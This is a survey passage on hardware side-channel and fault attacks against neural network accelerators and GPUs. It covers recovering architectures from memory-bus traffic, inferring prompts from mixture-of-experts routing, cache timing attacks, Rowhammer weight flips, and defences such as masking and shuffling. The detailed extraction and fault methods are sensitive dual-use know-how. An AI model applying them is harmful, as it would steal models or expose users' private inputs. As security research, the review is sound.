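Cache attacks infer memory addresses from timing. An attacker who can open an accelerator may be able to read the addresses directly from the bus between the chip and its memory. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the data on the bus is unencrypted, the attacker can copy the whole network as it passes. Encryption prevents copying but leaves the addresses, timing and volume of the traffic visible.

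### Reading layers off the memory bus

Hua and colleagues showed in 2018 how much this traffic reveals about a convolutional network. Their attacker can feed inputs to the accelerator and see the address, time and direction (read or write) of every memory access, but cannot see anything inside the chip. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, describe the attack in three phases.

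The first phase finds the boundaries between layers. While it computes a layer, the accelerator reads inputs and weights and writes outputs. The next layer takes those outputs as its inputs, so it has begun as soon as the chip reads an address that the previous layer wrote. The attacker then counts the addresses used between two boundaries. Weights are easy to pick out because the chip only ever reads them. Each layer thus gives three totals:

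inputs = W_in² · C_in

outputs = W_out² · C_out

weights = K² · C_in · C_out

where W_in and W_out are the widths of the layer's input and output, C_in and C_out the numbers of channels, and K the width of a kernel.

In the second phase, the attacker looks for whole-number dimensions that fit the traffic. For example, the second layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has an input 27 pixels wide with 96 channels, and the attacker would see 614,400 weights and 43,264 outputs cross the bus. Dividing the weights by 96 gives K² · C_out = 6,400, and combining this with the output count gives W_out = 2.6 · K. For W_out to be a whole number, the kernel's width K must be a multiple of 5. A width of 5 means 256 kernels and an output 13 pixels wide, while a width of 10 means 64 kernels and an output 26 pixels wide. The attacker can discard a width of 20 because it would make the output almost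 twice as wide as the input.

Running time can rule out some of the remaining designs. With kernels 5 pixels wide, the output could be 13 pixels wide because of a pooling layer, as in the real AlexNet, or a stride of two. The stride would cut the multiplications to less than a quarter, and the attacker would notice the shorter running time. But the design with kernels 10 pixels wide needs only 7% fewer multiplications than the real one, so Hua and colleagues kept both. That left two designs for the first layer, two for the second and third together, one for the fourth and six for the fifth, which combine into 24 possible networks.

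In the third phase, the attacker trains every candidate and keeps the most accurate. The 24 networks reached accuracies between 46.5% and 58.8%. AlexNet, the victim's network, came fourth at 57.3%, so the attacker would keep a different, more accurate network.

The researchers also tried SqueezeNet, a compact network made of repeated blocks, some with bypasses around them. The attack could detect the bypasses because each one appears on the bus as a layer reading data that a much earlier layer wrote. Kurian and colleagues' electromagnetic traces of the Edge TPU could not show such connections. The attack left 329 possible networks, or nine if the attacker assumed that all the blocks had the same design. Three rounds of training, instead of the usual 70 or so, were enough to identify the weaker candidates.

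Later results were similar. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava simulated the memory traffic of four networks with four to eight layers and found between one and eight candidate architectures for each. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) reports full recovery of well-known networks on two kinds of accelerator, one that keeps weights in place while other data moves and one that keeps outputs in place.

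According to Batina and colleagues, Hua and colleagues measured the traffic through a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit they had installed themselves. The experiment therefore shows what an attacker could do with a complete record of the traffic, but not how hard it is to get one from a real product.

### What skipped zeros give away

Because of ReLU, a layer's output often contains many zeros. Some accelerators save time by not writing these to memory. The amount of traffic then depends on the data, and an attacker who sees only the writes can tell whether a neuron's output was zero.

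Suppose the attacker sets all of a neuron's inputs to zero except one, x, and raises it gradually. The output appears on the bus once the total passes zero, and at that point

w · x + b = 0, so w / b = −1 / x

where w is the weight and b the bias. If the output first appears at x = 1.5, the weight is −2/3 of the bias, as it would be for a weight of 2 and a bias of −3. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that the attacker finds the crossing point by binary search and repeats the process for other weights. If the weight and bias have the same sign, no positive value of x will do, and the attacker needs a second input to bring the total to zero.

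Coqueret and colleagues later solved the same kind of equation on a microcontroller, where the attacker again learns the weights only relative to one another. Batina and colleagues objected that the attack depends on a very specific operation. The objection is fair, because an accelerator that writes zeros like any other number does not leak in this way.

Accelerators that do skip zeros, however, can leak more than the weights. Wu, Tiwari and colleagues (2021), in *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, inferred a network's output from its memory traffic, which threatens the privacy of the user who submitted the image. *SparseLock* (2023) describes an attack on the network's architecture that uses the edges of the image. A kernel at the edge lies partly outside the image, so the number of nonzero outputs differs between the edge and the centre by an amount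 that depends on the kernel's width.

### Memory traffic on a GPU

Hua and colleagues' equations require exact totals, which a GPU's memory bus does not provide. The GPU's caches absorb part of the traffic, and its software may compute the same convolution by any of several methods. *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a neural network to recognise layers from approximate measurements.

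A GPU runs each layer as one or more short routines. For each routine, the attacker records how long it took, how much it read and wrote, and how far back in the sequence its input came from. A classifier that used measurements from only one routine at a time misidentified about 30% of the routines. But designers tend to arrange layers in familiar orders. A convolution is often followed by a ReLU and rarely by a fully connected layer. To make use of these patterns, Hu and colleagues borrowed a method from speech recognition that uses the likely order of words to identify unclear sounds.

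They trained it on randomly generated networks and tested it on published ones, using an Nvidia K40. The error rate is the number of corrections needed divided by the number of layers. It was 1.7% for VGG-19, 4.0% for ResNet-34, 6.8% for ResNet-152 and 14.4% for a large version of NASNet, which has much more complicated connections.

The attack gives only approximate layer sizes, which come mostly from the ReLU layers. More than 98% of those layers' reads miss the cache and cross the bus, so the volume of traffic is close to the true amount of data. Hu and colleagues built four substitutes for a ResNet-18 by picking settings at random from those that fitted the approximate sizes. They used these substitutes to design adversarial images meant to make the victim model see a category of the attacker's choice. The images succeeded 75.9% of the time, compared with 43% for images made with substitutes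 from the ResNet family and at most 25.5% for those made with other published designs.

The attack assumes that the attacker has physical access to the GPU and probes its buses. In the experiment, the researchers instead read the traffic volumes from the GPU's own performance counters, which give much cleaner measurements than a probe would. To test the effect of noise, they distorted these measurements. When they raised the maximum distortion from 5% to 30%, the average error rate rose from 8% to 16%.

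*Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (2022) adapts the method to systems where the CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, and reports about 95% accuracy in inferring the order of the layers.

### Taking turns on one GPU

Attackers without access to the board can run their own program on the victim's GPU. When two programs share an Nvidia GPU, the GPU normally runs them in turns, called time slices. Leaky DNN, an attack published in 2020, uses the delays when the GPU switches between programs.

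In the attack Mohammadi and colleagues describe, the attacker runs many small programs beside the victim's. These slow the victim down, which spreads each layer over more turns and gives the attacker more readings from it. By the definition used here, the attack is therefore not purely passive. The attacker collects the readings with CUPTI, Nvidia's profiling tool. Neural networks then infer the type of each layer and settings such as the number of kernels, and rules about common designs correct unlikely sequences. Mohammadi and colleagues write that the attack reconstructed ZFNet and VGG-16, two image classifiers, with high precision, but give no percentage.

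Relying on the profiling tool limits the attack, because reading performance counters requires special privileges. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't use the tool and instead times an empty loop. Suppose the loop needs 3 milliseconds of GPU time and a turn lasts at most 2. The GPU interrupts the loop, runs the victim, then finishes the loop. If this takes 4.4 milliseconds in total, the victim's turn lasted about 1.4.

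From the sequence of these durations, an attacker could identify which of 20 known image classifiers the victim was training. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 94.4% across three GPU generations. It fell to 85.9% when a fixed number of other programs were running, and to 50.2% in the worst case, when the number kept changing. This attack needs fewer privileges than Leaky DNN but recovers less, since it picks a network from a list and does not work out the layers of an unfamiliar one.

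### Spying from the GPU next door

Large models run on several GPUs joined by fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) found that a program on one GPU can spy on another through such a link. They used a DGX-1 server with eight P100 GPUs and needed only an ordinary user account.

Each P100 has a 4-megabyte second-level (L2) cache, which all its cores share. Dutta and colleagues timed memory accesses and found that data always goes into the cache of the GPU whose memory holds it, even when another GPU requested it. A spy on GPU B can therefore reserve memory on GPU A and use it for Prime+Probe on GPU A's cache. Unlike a spy on the same GPU, the attacker doesn't have to get a program scheduled next to the victim's, and defences that divide up a single GPU don't prevent the attack.

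The spy recorded which of 256 cache sets the victim used over time, and a classifier identified the victim's program with 99.91% accuracy. But the classifier chose among only six programs, all samples from Nvidia's toolkit, such as matrix multiplication and a histogram.

There is much less evidence on neural networks. Dutta and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, giving its one hidden layer 64, 128, 256 or 512 neurons. The average number of cache misses rose from 5,653 with 64 neurons to 10,197 with 512. This separates the four sizes, but eight times as many neurons caused only 1.8 times as many misses, so telling 500 neurons from 512 would be much harder. The researchers present this as a demonstration of the principle, and they worked on a machine with little other activity.

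The link between GPUs also leaks information. In *Beyond the Bridge* (2024), Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues identified applications from congestion on NVLink, without special permissions. *NVBleed* (2025) extends this to two generations of NVLink and to a spy in a different virtual machine from the victim. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes another channel between GPUs, through the host computer's memory. Identifying an application gives an attacker much less than a copy of a model, but it can help them choose a target.

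### Models that choose their own path

Many recent language models use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts per layer and uses six for each token. This saves much of the arithmetic but, like skipping zeros, makes the chip's work depend on the data.

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked how closely the choice of experts follows the text. They gave DeepSeek-V2 Lite synthetic medical prompts and compared the routing for different illnesses. Of the model's 1,664 experts, 353 received significantly different numbers of tokens for the common cold than for haemophilia. Between liver and colon cancer, which are more alike, 85 experts differed significantly.

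As with lookups in the embedding table, an attacker learns less about the prompt than about the answer. For the prompt, they learn how many tokens went to each expert but not which tokens, whereas they see a separate pattern of experts for each token of the answer.

On a GPU, Ding and colleagues observed the experts by reading the performance counters and by monitoring the TLB, a small cache of recent memory-address translations. On a CPU, they measured how much of the ordinary cache the victim occupied and which parts of the model it loaded. In tests on a workstation with an RTX A6000, they report a 99.8% success rate in inferring patients' private information from prompts and 92.8% in reconstructing answers. However, the attacker needs access to the GPU's counters and must share the software library that runs the model. On a CPU, the attacker's program must run on the same core as the victim.

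In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) told apart two known configurations of a mixture-of-experts model on an A100, a data-centre GPU, without using counters. They were right 94.17% of the time on their main measure.

| Attack | Device | Attacker's access | What it recovered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Accelerator for convolutional networks | Addresses on the memory bus | Architecture | 24 candidates for AlexNet, 9 for SqueezeNet |
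| Hu and colleagues | Nvidia K40 | Memory and control buses, imitated with counters | Order of layers | 1.7% to 14.4% errors |
| Leaky DNN | Shared Nvidia GPU | Own programs and a profiler | Layer types and settings | ZFNet and VGG-16 reconstructed |
| Kim and colleagues | Three generations of Nvidia GPU | Own program | Which of 20 networks | F1 score of 94.4% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Eight linked P100s | Own program on another GPU | Which of six programs | 99.91% |
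| Ding and colleagues | RTX A6000 and a CPU | Counters and a shared library on the GPU | Prompts and answers | 99.8% and 92.8% |

### Confidential computing

Nvidia's newer data-centre GPUs have a confidential-computing mode, which is meant to let customers run a model without trusting the cloud operator. Papers disagree about what it encrypts. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 protects data moving between the CPU and GPU, but not the GPU's memory or NVLink, and the newer B100 protects all three. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also lists GPU memory and NVLink as encrypted. But *CloakLM* (2026) says that on both generations the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory and protected only by access controls.

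Even full encryption would leave a side channel, because the timing of the GPU's work would still be visible. *Telekine* (2020) demonstrated this before GPUs had a confidential mode, with an attack that sorted ImageNet pictures into the right categories using only the times at which a GPU's routines ran. The operator of a cloud machine, whom the confidential mode is supposed to keep out, is well placed to observe these times.

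Another Nvidia feature, MIG, splits one GPU into instances with separate cores and memory. This should stop customers in different instances from disturbing each other's caches, though the separation may be incomplete. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the confidential mode, cites work that challenges MIG's isolation through the TLB. Programs inside the same instance still take turns using it, and Fu and colleagues' attack worked in that setting.

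### Chips without a cache to attack

Tajik and Ganji's survey cited no cache attack on an accelerator. A year after its last revision, Dutta and colleagues published what they describe as the first Prime+Probe attack on a GPU's L2 cache.

There is still hardly any direct evidence for TPU-type chips, possibly because of how they are designed. Potluri and Koushanfar describe a typical one as feeding its multipliers from on-chip buffers and queues. In many such chips, software decides in advance what each buffer will hold and when. A buffer managed this way always takes the same time to respond, and a second program can't accidentally push data out of it, so Prime+Probe has nothing to measure. *SparseLock* reviewed attacks on the architecture of non-sparse networks and judged that only the one by Hua and colleagues applied to accelerators. It excluded both *DeepSniffer* and the cache attack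 by Yan and colleagues.

However, managing memory in software does not hide the traffic to external memory. It may even help an attacker, because no cache filters the accesses and the schedule is the same on every run. On these chips, the memory bus reveals much of what a cache would, but only to an attacker who has physical access to the board or has hidden a circuit in it.

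## Countermeasures and how well they hold

Power traces, caches and memory buses carry different information, so no single defence covers them all. Designers have defended against power and electromagnetic attacks mostly with masking, a method from cryptography. Masking splits each sensitive value into random shares, so no single value on the chip depends on the secret.

### Splitting a value in two

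Suppose a chip uses four-bit numbers, in which 16 wraps round to 0. To mask the number 3, the chip draws a random number, say 13, and subtracts it from 3 to get −10, which wraps round to 6. It stores the two shares, 13 and 6, which add up to 19, or 3 after wrapping. Next time it might store 4 and 15. Each share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15, so an attacker who predicts one stored value at a time finds no correlation.

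Addition is easy to mask because the chip can add the shares separately. If the chip works modulo 16, it can store 2 as the shares 5 and 13, and 3 as the shares 13 and 6. The first shares add up to 18, which is 2 modulo 16, and the second shares add up to 19, which is 3. Adding these results gives 5, the right answer for 2 + 3. Multiplying both shares by the same weight also works. In both cases, the chip does the arithmetic twice, once for each share.

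ReLU is harder because the chip has to determine whether the value is negative. Working modulo 16, it might store 3 as 13 and 6, and −3 as 13 and 0. Neither share alone reveals the sign, and adding them would recreate the value that masking hides. Comparing two scores to find the more likely category causes the same problem.

Boolean masking combines the shares with XOR (⊕) instead of addition. This makes the sign easy to handle because it is a single bit, but addition becomes resource-intensive because carries link each bit to the next. Lee and colleagues explain that designers must either keep converting between Boolean and arithmetic shares or rebuild all the arithmetic from masked logic gates.

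### MaskedNet's attack and defence

*MaskedNet* describes the first neural network accelerator with masking. Dubey and colleagues first attacked an unprotected version on an FPGA running at 24 MHz. This version ran a binarized network that recognised handwritten digits and had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons.

The hardware adds the inputs in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on through ten stages. Each register in the second stage holds a sum of four pixels, each added or subtracted according to its weight, so the four weights have only 16 possible combinations. The researchers used CPA to test each combination, and the right one stood out with 99.99% confidence after about 40,000 to 45,000 traces. The combination with all four signs reversed also stood out, as they expected.

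One masked design splits each pixel into two shares, a random number and the pixel value minus that number, and runs both through the same adders. Because ordinary subtraction does not wrap around, the sign of the second share leaks information about the pixel. It is positive about 75% of the time for pixels in the brighter half of the range, compared with 25% for darker ones. The design therefore computes the sign bit with balanced logic, which pairs each signal with its opposite and resets both before each step to keep power consumption nearly constant.

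To find the sign of a neuron's total without adding the two shares, they used a chain of 19 small lookup tables. These work out the carries one bit at a time and hide each carry with a fresh random bit. For the final comparison between categories, the circuit has to check whether a₁ + a₂ ≥ b₁ + b₂, where each side is one score in two shares. The researchers rearranged this as

(a₁ − b₂) + (a₂ − b₁) ≥ 0

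which never combines two shares of the same score and lets the chip reuse the sign circuit.

| Target | Attack or test | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected design | Ordinary correlation | Succeeded at about 40,000 to 45,000 |
| Masked design, random numbers switched off | Ordinary correlation | Succeeded at about 200 |
| Masked design | Ordinary correlation | Failed with 100,000 |
| Masked design, activation function | Second-order correlation | Succeeded at about 3,700 |
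| Masked design, sign bit | Difference between averages | Detected leakage at about 40,000 |

*MaskedNet* states in its abstract that attacking the unprotected implementation takes 200 traces. That figure comes from the masked circuit with its random number generator switched off, not from the original circuit.

A second-order attack uses how much the signal varies as well as its average. Suppose a chip splits one bit into two shares and processes both at once. For a 0, the shares are both 0 or both 1, so the number of 1 bits is either zero or two. For a 1, the shares differ, so exactly one is 1. The average is the same in both cases, but only a 0 makes the signal vary. An attacker can detect this by subtracting the average from each reading and squaring the result before calculating correlations.

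The second-order attack on the masked design took fewer traces than the ordinary attack on the unprotected one. The two attacks targeted different parts of the circuit, so this does not show that masking weakened the chip. However, the ordinary attack's failure after 100,000 traces is little evidence that the design resists an attacker who squares the readings. Dubey and colleagues included the second-order attack to show that they had collected enough traces for a fair test. They note that their board had unusually little electrical noise and that attacking a real device would require more traces. Splitting each value into more shares would also make the attack harder, but it would add overhead.

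Masking increased the time per image from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles, a factor of about 2.3, although the figure in the abstract is 2.8. The masked circuit also needed about 2.3 times as many lookup tables and registers.

### Stronger masking and its price

The same group later protected an entire network with Boolean masking. According to *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023), this took only 3.5% more time but 5.9 times the area. *Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks* (Maji, 2022) reports a 101-fold delay, but counts only 50 multiply-accumulate operations. The figures probably differ because a long pipeline of masked gates is slow to deliver its first result but then delivers results steadily.

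Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) combined Boolean masking with a random order of operations. The masking resisted first-order attacks that used millions of traces, and the random order hindered a simple second-order attack. Area multiplied by delay rose by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4.

These designs used binarized networks. *A Threshold-Implementation-Based Neural-Network Accelerator Securing Model Parameters and Inputs* (Maji, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) presents a chip that works with larger numbers and protects both weights and inputs. A threshold implementation is a form of Boolean masking that uses three shares and gives each part of the circuit access to at most two. Signals arrive at a gate at slightly different times, causing brief glitches that can mix the shares available there, and the two-share limit prevents a glitch from combining all three.

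Using this method for ordinary multiplication and addition would have raised the accelerator's energy use by a factor of 37.9, according to Lee and colleagues. The designers restricted the weights to powers of two, which turns each multiplication into a bit shift. They found that this hardly affected accuracy in detecting irregular heartbeats or epileptic seizures. In the finished chip, a multiply-accumulate operation used 11.5 picojoules instead of 2.1, and the chip took up 64% more area and ran 1.4 times as long.

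Maji reports that TVLA, the leakage test that compares fixed and random values, detected leakage from the unprotected circuit after about 1,200 traces but none from the protected one after two million. A test with two million traces is much stronger evidence than one with 100,000, but the chip was small and built for small networks. Lee and colleagues warn that designers cannot assume the same overhead for large floating-point accelerators, where repeated conversion between shares may add too much.

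### Changing the order of operations

Shuffling makes the chip perform its multiplications in a random order, so the attacker does not know when it uses a particular weight. If an operation happens at the expected moment with probability p, an attacker who looks only at that moment needs about 1/p² times as many traces as without shuffling, as Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2025) explain in *MACPruning*. With 100 multiplications in random order, that is 10,000 times as many. But if the attacker adds up the readings from all 100 moments, the other 99 multiplications act as noise, much like parallel multipliers, and the attack needs only about 100 times as many traces.

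Shuffling usually adds less overhead than masking on a microcontroller. Ding and colleagues cite earlier work in which shuffling added 18% to the running time, while masking added 127% to the number of clock cycles. But the program must keep the shuffled order secret. *BlackJack* (2023) describes an attack that undermines shuffling in software and proposes a hardware unit inside the processor to do the shuffling instead. The usual shuffling algorithm uses division, which can leak information about the order through the chip's power use.

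An accelerator that performs its multiplications in parallel leaves less room to randomise their order. Designers can also randomise which processing element handles each multiplication, which makes it harder to target one weight with a small probe. Lee and colleagues report that one design that does this needs roughly double the area and power, or more.

### Alternating between versions on the Edge TPU

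Most of these defences require changes to the chip, so they cannot protect existing devices. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) proposes a defence for Google's Edge TPU that changes only how developers train the network. They train several versions of each layer and, for each inference, choose one version of each layer at random. Ten layers with three versions each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations.

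During training, the program also picks versions at random, so every version learns to work with every version of the neighbouring layers. An extra term in the training objective pushes the versions' weights apart. The Edge TPU cannot follow "if" instructions, so the program multiplies the chosen version by one and the others by zero, then adds the results.

Google's compiler requires fixed weights for convolutions, so the chip has to run all the versions in random order and discard the unwanted outputs. Each version's weights are therefore in use on every run. With three versions, they are in use at one of three moments, so by the rule for shuffling, an attacker targeting one version would need only about nine times as many traces.

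In TVLA, a score above 4.5 counts as leakage. On a small network for handwritten digits, using two versions of each layer reduced the second layer's peak TVLA score from 312 to 101. The first layer's score fell only from 155 to 152, because the signal there depends mainly on the input.

With eight versions that differed much more, most of the second layer's scores fell below 4.5, though the peak was slightly higher. The first layer still reached 42. But this test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000, and a TVLA score grows roughly with the square root of the number of traces, so a score of 4.5 would become about 10 with 100,000. According to Kurian and colleagues' own analysis, the random versions add variation to the signal but don't change the difference between the averages, so the defence makes leakage harder to detect without removing it.

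On a version of EfficientNet, using three versions of each of the first two layers reduced peak scores by 71.4% for the first layer and 48.8% for the second. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.1%, and inference time rose from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds. The researchers did not try to extract weights from the protected networks, so it is unclear how many more traces an attacker would need. They also say that the method does not protect inputs. The two earlier attacks on this chip recovered layer settings and input images rather than weights.

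### Double Strike

*MACPruning* proposed a lower-overhead defence for microcontrollers. Image classifiers can often work without all of an image's pixels, so the program skips a random selection in each inference, along with the multiplications that use them. This changes the partial sums and the timing of later multiplications, and the attacker does not know which products are missing. To preserve accuracy, the program never skips the most important pixels.

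Ding and colleagues protected only the first layer, because an attacker has to recover it before the others. If the program skips each pixel half the time, only one run in 32 has the fifth multiplication at its most likely moment and the four earlier ones following one particular pattern. By their formula, the attack would then need 1,024 (32²) times as many traces, and this factor quadruples with each further weight. They put the increase in running time at less than 3%.

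Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (*Double Strike*, 2026) broke this defence by reading the skips from the trace. They tested only this defence, although the paper's title refers to approximation-based countermeasures in general. The original code was not public, so they wrote their own version for a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. The program checks whether a pixel is important and, if not, whether to skip it. Each outcome runs different instructions, which produce patterns of different length and shape in the trace.

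The attack has four steps:

1. Identify the patterns for an important pixel, an unimportant pixel that the program uses, and one that it skips.
2. Slide these patterns along each trace to label every operation.
3. Set the skipped pixels to zero in the known input, so that the predicted partial sums are right again.
4. Cut out the parts of the trace for important pixels and join them, so that the same operation lines up in every trace.

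The attacker can then use ordinary correlation. Casalino and colleagues used 50,000 traces to target 35 weights, seven in each of five neurons, of which 25 were important. They recovered three of the important weights without the preparation and 24 with it. They had also failed to recover the remaining one from an unprotected network. With the preparation, they recovered the ten unimportant weights too, because the chip still leaked information about one weight while processing the next.

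As in the *BarraCUDA* experiments, the attacker received the true values of all earlier weights when attacking each new one. The test therefore shows that the defence no longer hid the weights, but not that an attacker could copy the whole layer without being given those values.

According to the paper, removing the "if" instructions would not solve the problem, because skipping a multiplication still looks different from doing it. After enough runs, an attacker could infer that the pixels the program has never skipped are the important ones. The paper describes this second attack but does not test it.

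The original security estimate applied only to attackers who could not tell which operations were missing, and the first-order test of *MaskedNet* applied only to attackers who did not square the readings. A leakage test can reveal a weakness, but a pass means only that the testers found no leak in the traces they collected using the statistics they tried. If they detect nothing in two million traces, a simple attack is less likely to work, but an attacker who finds a better way to combine or align the readings may need far fewer traces.

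### Defending caches

Partitioning gives each program its own part of the cache, so a spy cannot push out the victim's data or notice when the victim pushes out the spy's. This stops Prime+Probe in the partitioned cache. It may not stop Flush+Reload, which relies on both programs reading the same copy of a library or file. Operators can prevent this sharing by giving the victim a private copy, blocking other programs from reading the model's file and turning off page deduplication.

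The attack by Weiss and colleagues read a private table through the L1 cache, but it also needed a shared library to time its reads. A defender could stop it by giving the victim its own copy of the library or by keeping untrusted programs off the victim's core, though neither measure alone is enough against all cache attacks.

Mohammadi and colleagues also describe caches that keep changing which addresses belong to which set. They say this neutralises both Prime+Probe and Flush+Reload, but Flush+Reload uses the shared address directly, so changing its set may not help. They also say that partitioning uses more memory and slows shared systems, and that remapping slows memory access, but they give no measurements.

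A more thorough solution is to make the program access the same addresses regardless of the data. A program running a language model could hide which row of the embedding table it needs by reading every row for every token. Llama 3.1 8B's table has about 128,000 rows of 8,192 bytes, so this would require reading about a gigabyte per token, or 100 gigabytes a second at 100 tokens a second. Hiding the architecture in the same way would require padding different layers to the same size, which would also add arithmetic.

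Decoy accesses add less overhead, but an attacker who can observe the same computation repeatedly can usually average out random ones. Defenders can also monitor the processor's performance counters for signs of an attack. Mohammadi and colleagues note that most such detectors were developed to protect cryptographic keys, not neural networks.

### Hiding memory traffic

Encryption leaves addresses visible on the memory bus. Oblivious RAM hides them by making the accesses an attacker sees independent of the real ones. Lee and colleagues write that it offers a theoretical guarantee but greatly increases delay and memory traffic.

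Several lighter methods can help hide a network's architecture on an accelerator. The chip can mix memory accesses from neighbouring layers to obscure the boundary between them, split one layer into several, keep some results on the chip or send dummy requests. A developer can also replace the network with one that does the same job but has a different architecture. In published tests, attackers who inferred the wrong architecture built less accurate copies. But these methods usually lack a proof of security, so an attacker who knows how they work may be able to undo them.

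Placing the memory in the same package as the processor, as many data-centre GPUs do, makes the bus much harder to probe. An accelerator that skips zeros can stop doing so, but this increases traffic.

### What each defence leaves open

| Defence | Secrets it helps protect | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Weights, and inputs in some designs | Second-order attacks; reading layers from the trace |
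| Shuffling | Mainly weights | Learning the order; combining readings from many moments |
| Several versions of each layer | Weights | Collecting more traces; attacks on inputs |
| Skipping pixels | Weights | *Double Strike* |
| Cache partitioning | Architecture, text | Flush+Reload on shared memory; power attacks |
| Private copies of files and libraries | Architecture, text | Prime+Probe; power attacks |
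| Memory encryption | Weights and inputs on the bus | Reading addresses and timing |
| Oblivious RAM or dummy traffic | Mainly architecture | Power attacks; undoing weak disguises |

The architecture is the hardest secret to hide from power measurements. Masking changes the values in a layer but not the order of the layers, and a masked convolution is still likely to look different from a masked pooling layer. An attacker may need new templates for the masked chip, but could record them on another chip of the same design.

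Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, would protect the inputs even from someone who could read every value on the chip. It is still very slow. Lee and colleagues write that removing the noise that builds up in the encrypted numbers can take several seconds to several minutes, and up to 95% of the total running time. Even with this encryption, the machine's activity could reveal which operations it was performing.

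## How passive attacks compare with fault injection

Fault injection is an active attack that makes a device miscalculate or corrupts the data it stores. Tajik and Ganji devote most of their survey to it. Most of the fault attacks they describe aim to make a network give wrong answers, not to steal its secrets.

### How a fault gets in

In a digital circuit, logic gates compute a result and a register stores it at the next clock tick. If the result is not ready in time, the register may store a wrong value. An attacker can cause this by briefly lowering the supply voltage, which slows the gates, or by shortening one clock cycle. *A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which the two methods produced identical faults. A timing fault may make a program on a processor skip an instruction, while on an accelerator it may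 corrupt a product or a partial sum.

Voltage and clock glitches affect the whole chip, while a magnetic pulse from a small coil affects mainly the area beneath it. A laser can flip a single bit, but the attacker usually has to remove the chip's packaging first. The costs below are Liu, Wang and colleagues' estimates from retail prices and published experiments.

| Method | What it disturbs | Access | Equipment |
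|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitch | Timing across the chip | Physical | $50 to $600 |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Timing in one area | Physical | $4,000 to over $10,000 |
| Laser | Individual bits or instructions | Physical, with the chip opened | $500 to over $50,000 |
| Rowhammer | Bits stored in memory | A program on the same machine | None |
| Power-hungry circuit | Timing in neighbouring circuits | A circuit on the same FPGA | None |

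Rowhammer targets DRAM, the main memory of most computers and graphics cards. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row regularly. Reading one row many times in quick succession makes the neighbouring rows leak faster, and a cell there may lose its bit before the next refresh. The attacker only needs a program that can read its own memory fast enough, but the victim's data has to be in a neighbouring row.

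Moini and colleagues used the common power supply of a shared FPGA to measure a neighbouring circuit's activity. An attacker can also use that supply to lower the neighbouring circuit's voltage. RAM-Jam, by Tajik, Ganji and colleagues, does this by causing collisions in memories with two access points. The collisions create brief short circuits, and the resulting voltage drop and heat cause faults in a neural network elsewhere on the chip. Both this attack and the passive one require a provider that lets customers share an FPGA.

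### What one flipped bit does to a weight

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo et al., 2019) uses the weight 0.15625 as an example. As a 32-bit floating-point number, it is 1.25 × 2⁻³. The format stores the exponent with 127 added, so −3 becomes 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11111100, or 252, which represents an exponent of 125. The weight becomes 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, or about 5 × 10³⁷. Flipping the most significant bit of the mantissa instead would change the original weight only to 0.21875.

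The 16-bit format has a shorter exponent field, so the same fault turns 0.15625 into 1.25 × 2¹³, or 10,240. Suppose this weight multiplies an input of 2, and the neuron's other products add up to −1. The total should be −0.6875, which ReLU turns into 0. After the flip, the total is about 20,480, which is likely to be far larger than any other value in the layer. If the weight had been −0.15625, the total after the flip would have been about −20,480, and ReLU would still have turned it into 0.

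This explains why Hong and colleagues found that roughly half of all weights were vulnerable. They tested 19 image classifiers and counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could cut accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. The share was between about 40% and 51% in 18 of the networks and 99% in the other, which used a version of ReLU that lets negative numbers through. Every network had at least one weight in which a bit flip could cut accuracy by more than 90%.

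"Terminal Brain Damage" tested every bit of every weight in eight small networks. A full test of the largest network, VGG-16, would have taken 942 days, so for VGG-16 and similar networks it tested only the top exponent bit in samples of 20,000 weights. In the five networks where it compared flip directions, all the harmful flips went from 0 to 1. The top exponent bit is 0 in any weight between −2 and 2, so nearly every weight can be flipped this way.

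Hong and colleagues then simulated Rowhammer using a database of bit flips from 12 memory set-ups. They assumed the attacker could cause flips in the victim program's memory but could not choose where. With up to 300 attempts per run, the attacker damaged VGG-16 in an average of 15.6 of the 25 runs on each set-up, ranging from 24 on the most vulnerable memory to one on a more resistant set-up. The program crashed in only six of the 300 runs across all set-ups, so an attacker would usually leave the network running but inaccurate.

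### Random faults and chosen ones

Many neural networks keep working when a few of their values are wrong. Tajik and Ganji warn that this tolerance depends on the network's size, architecture and training, and that small networks may lack it.

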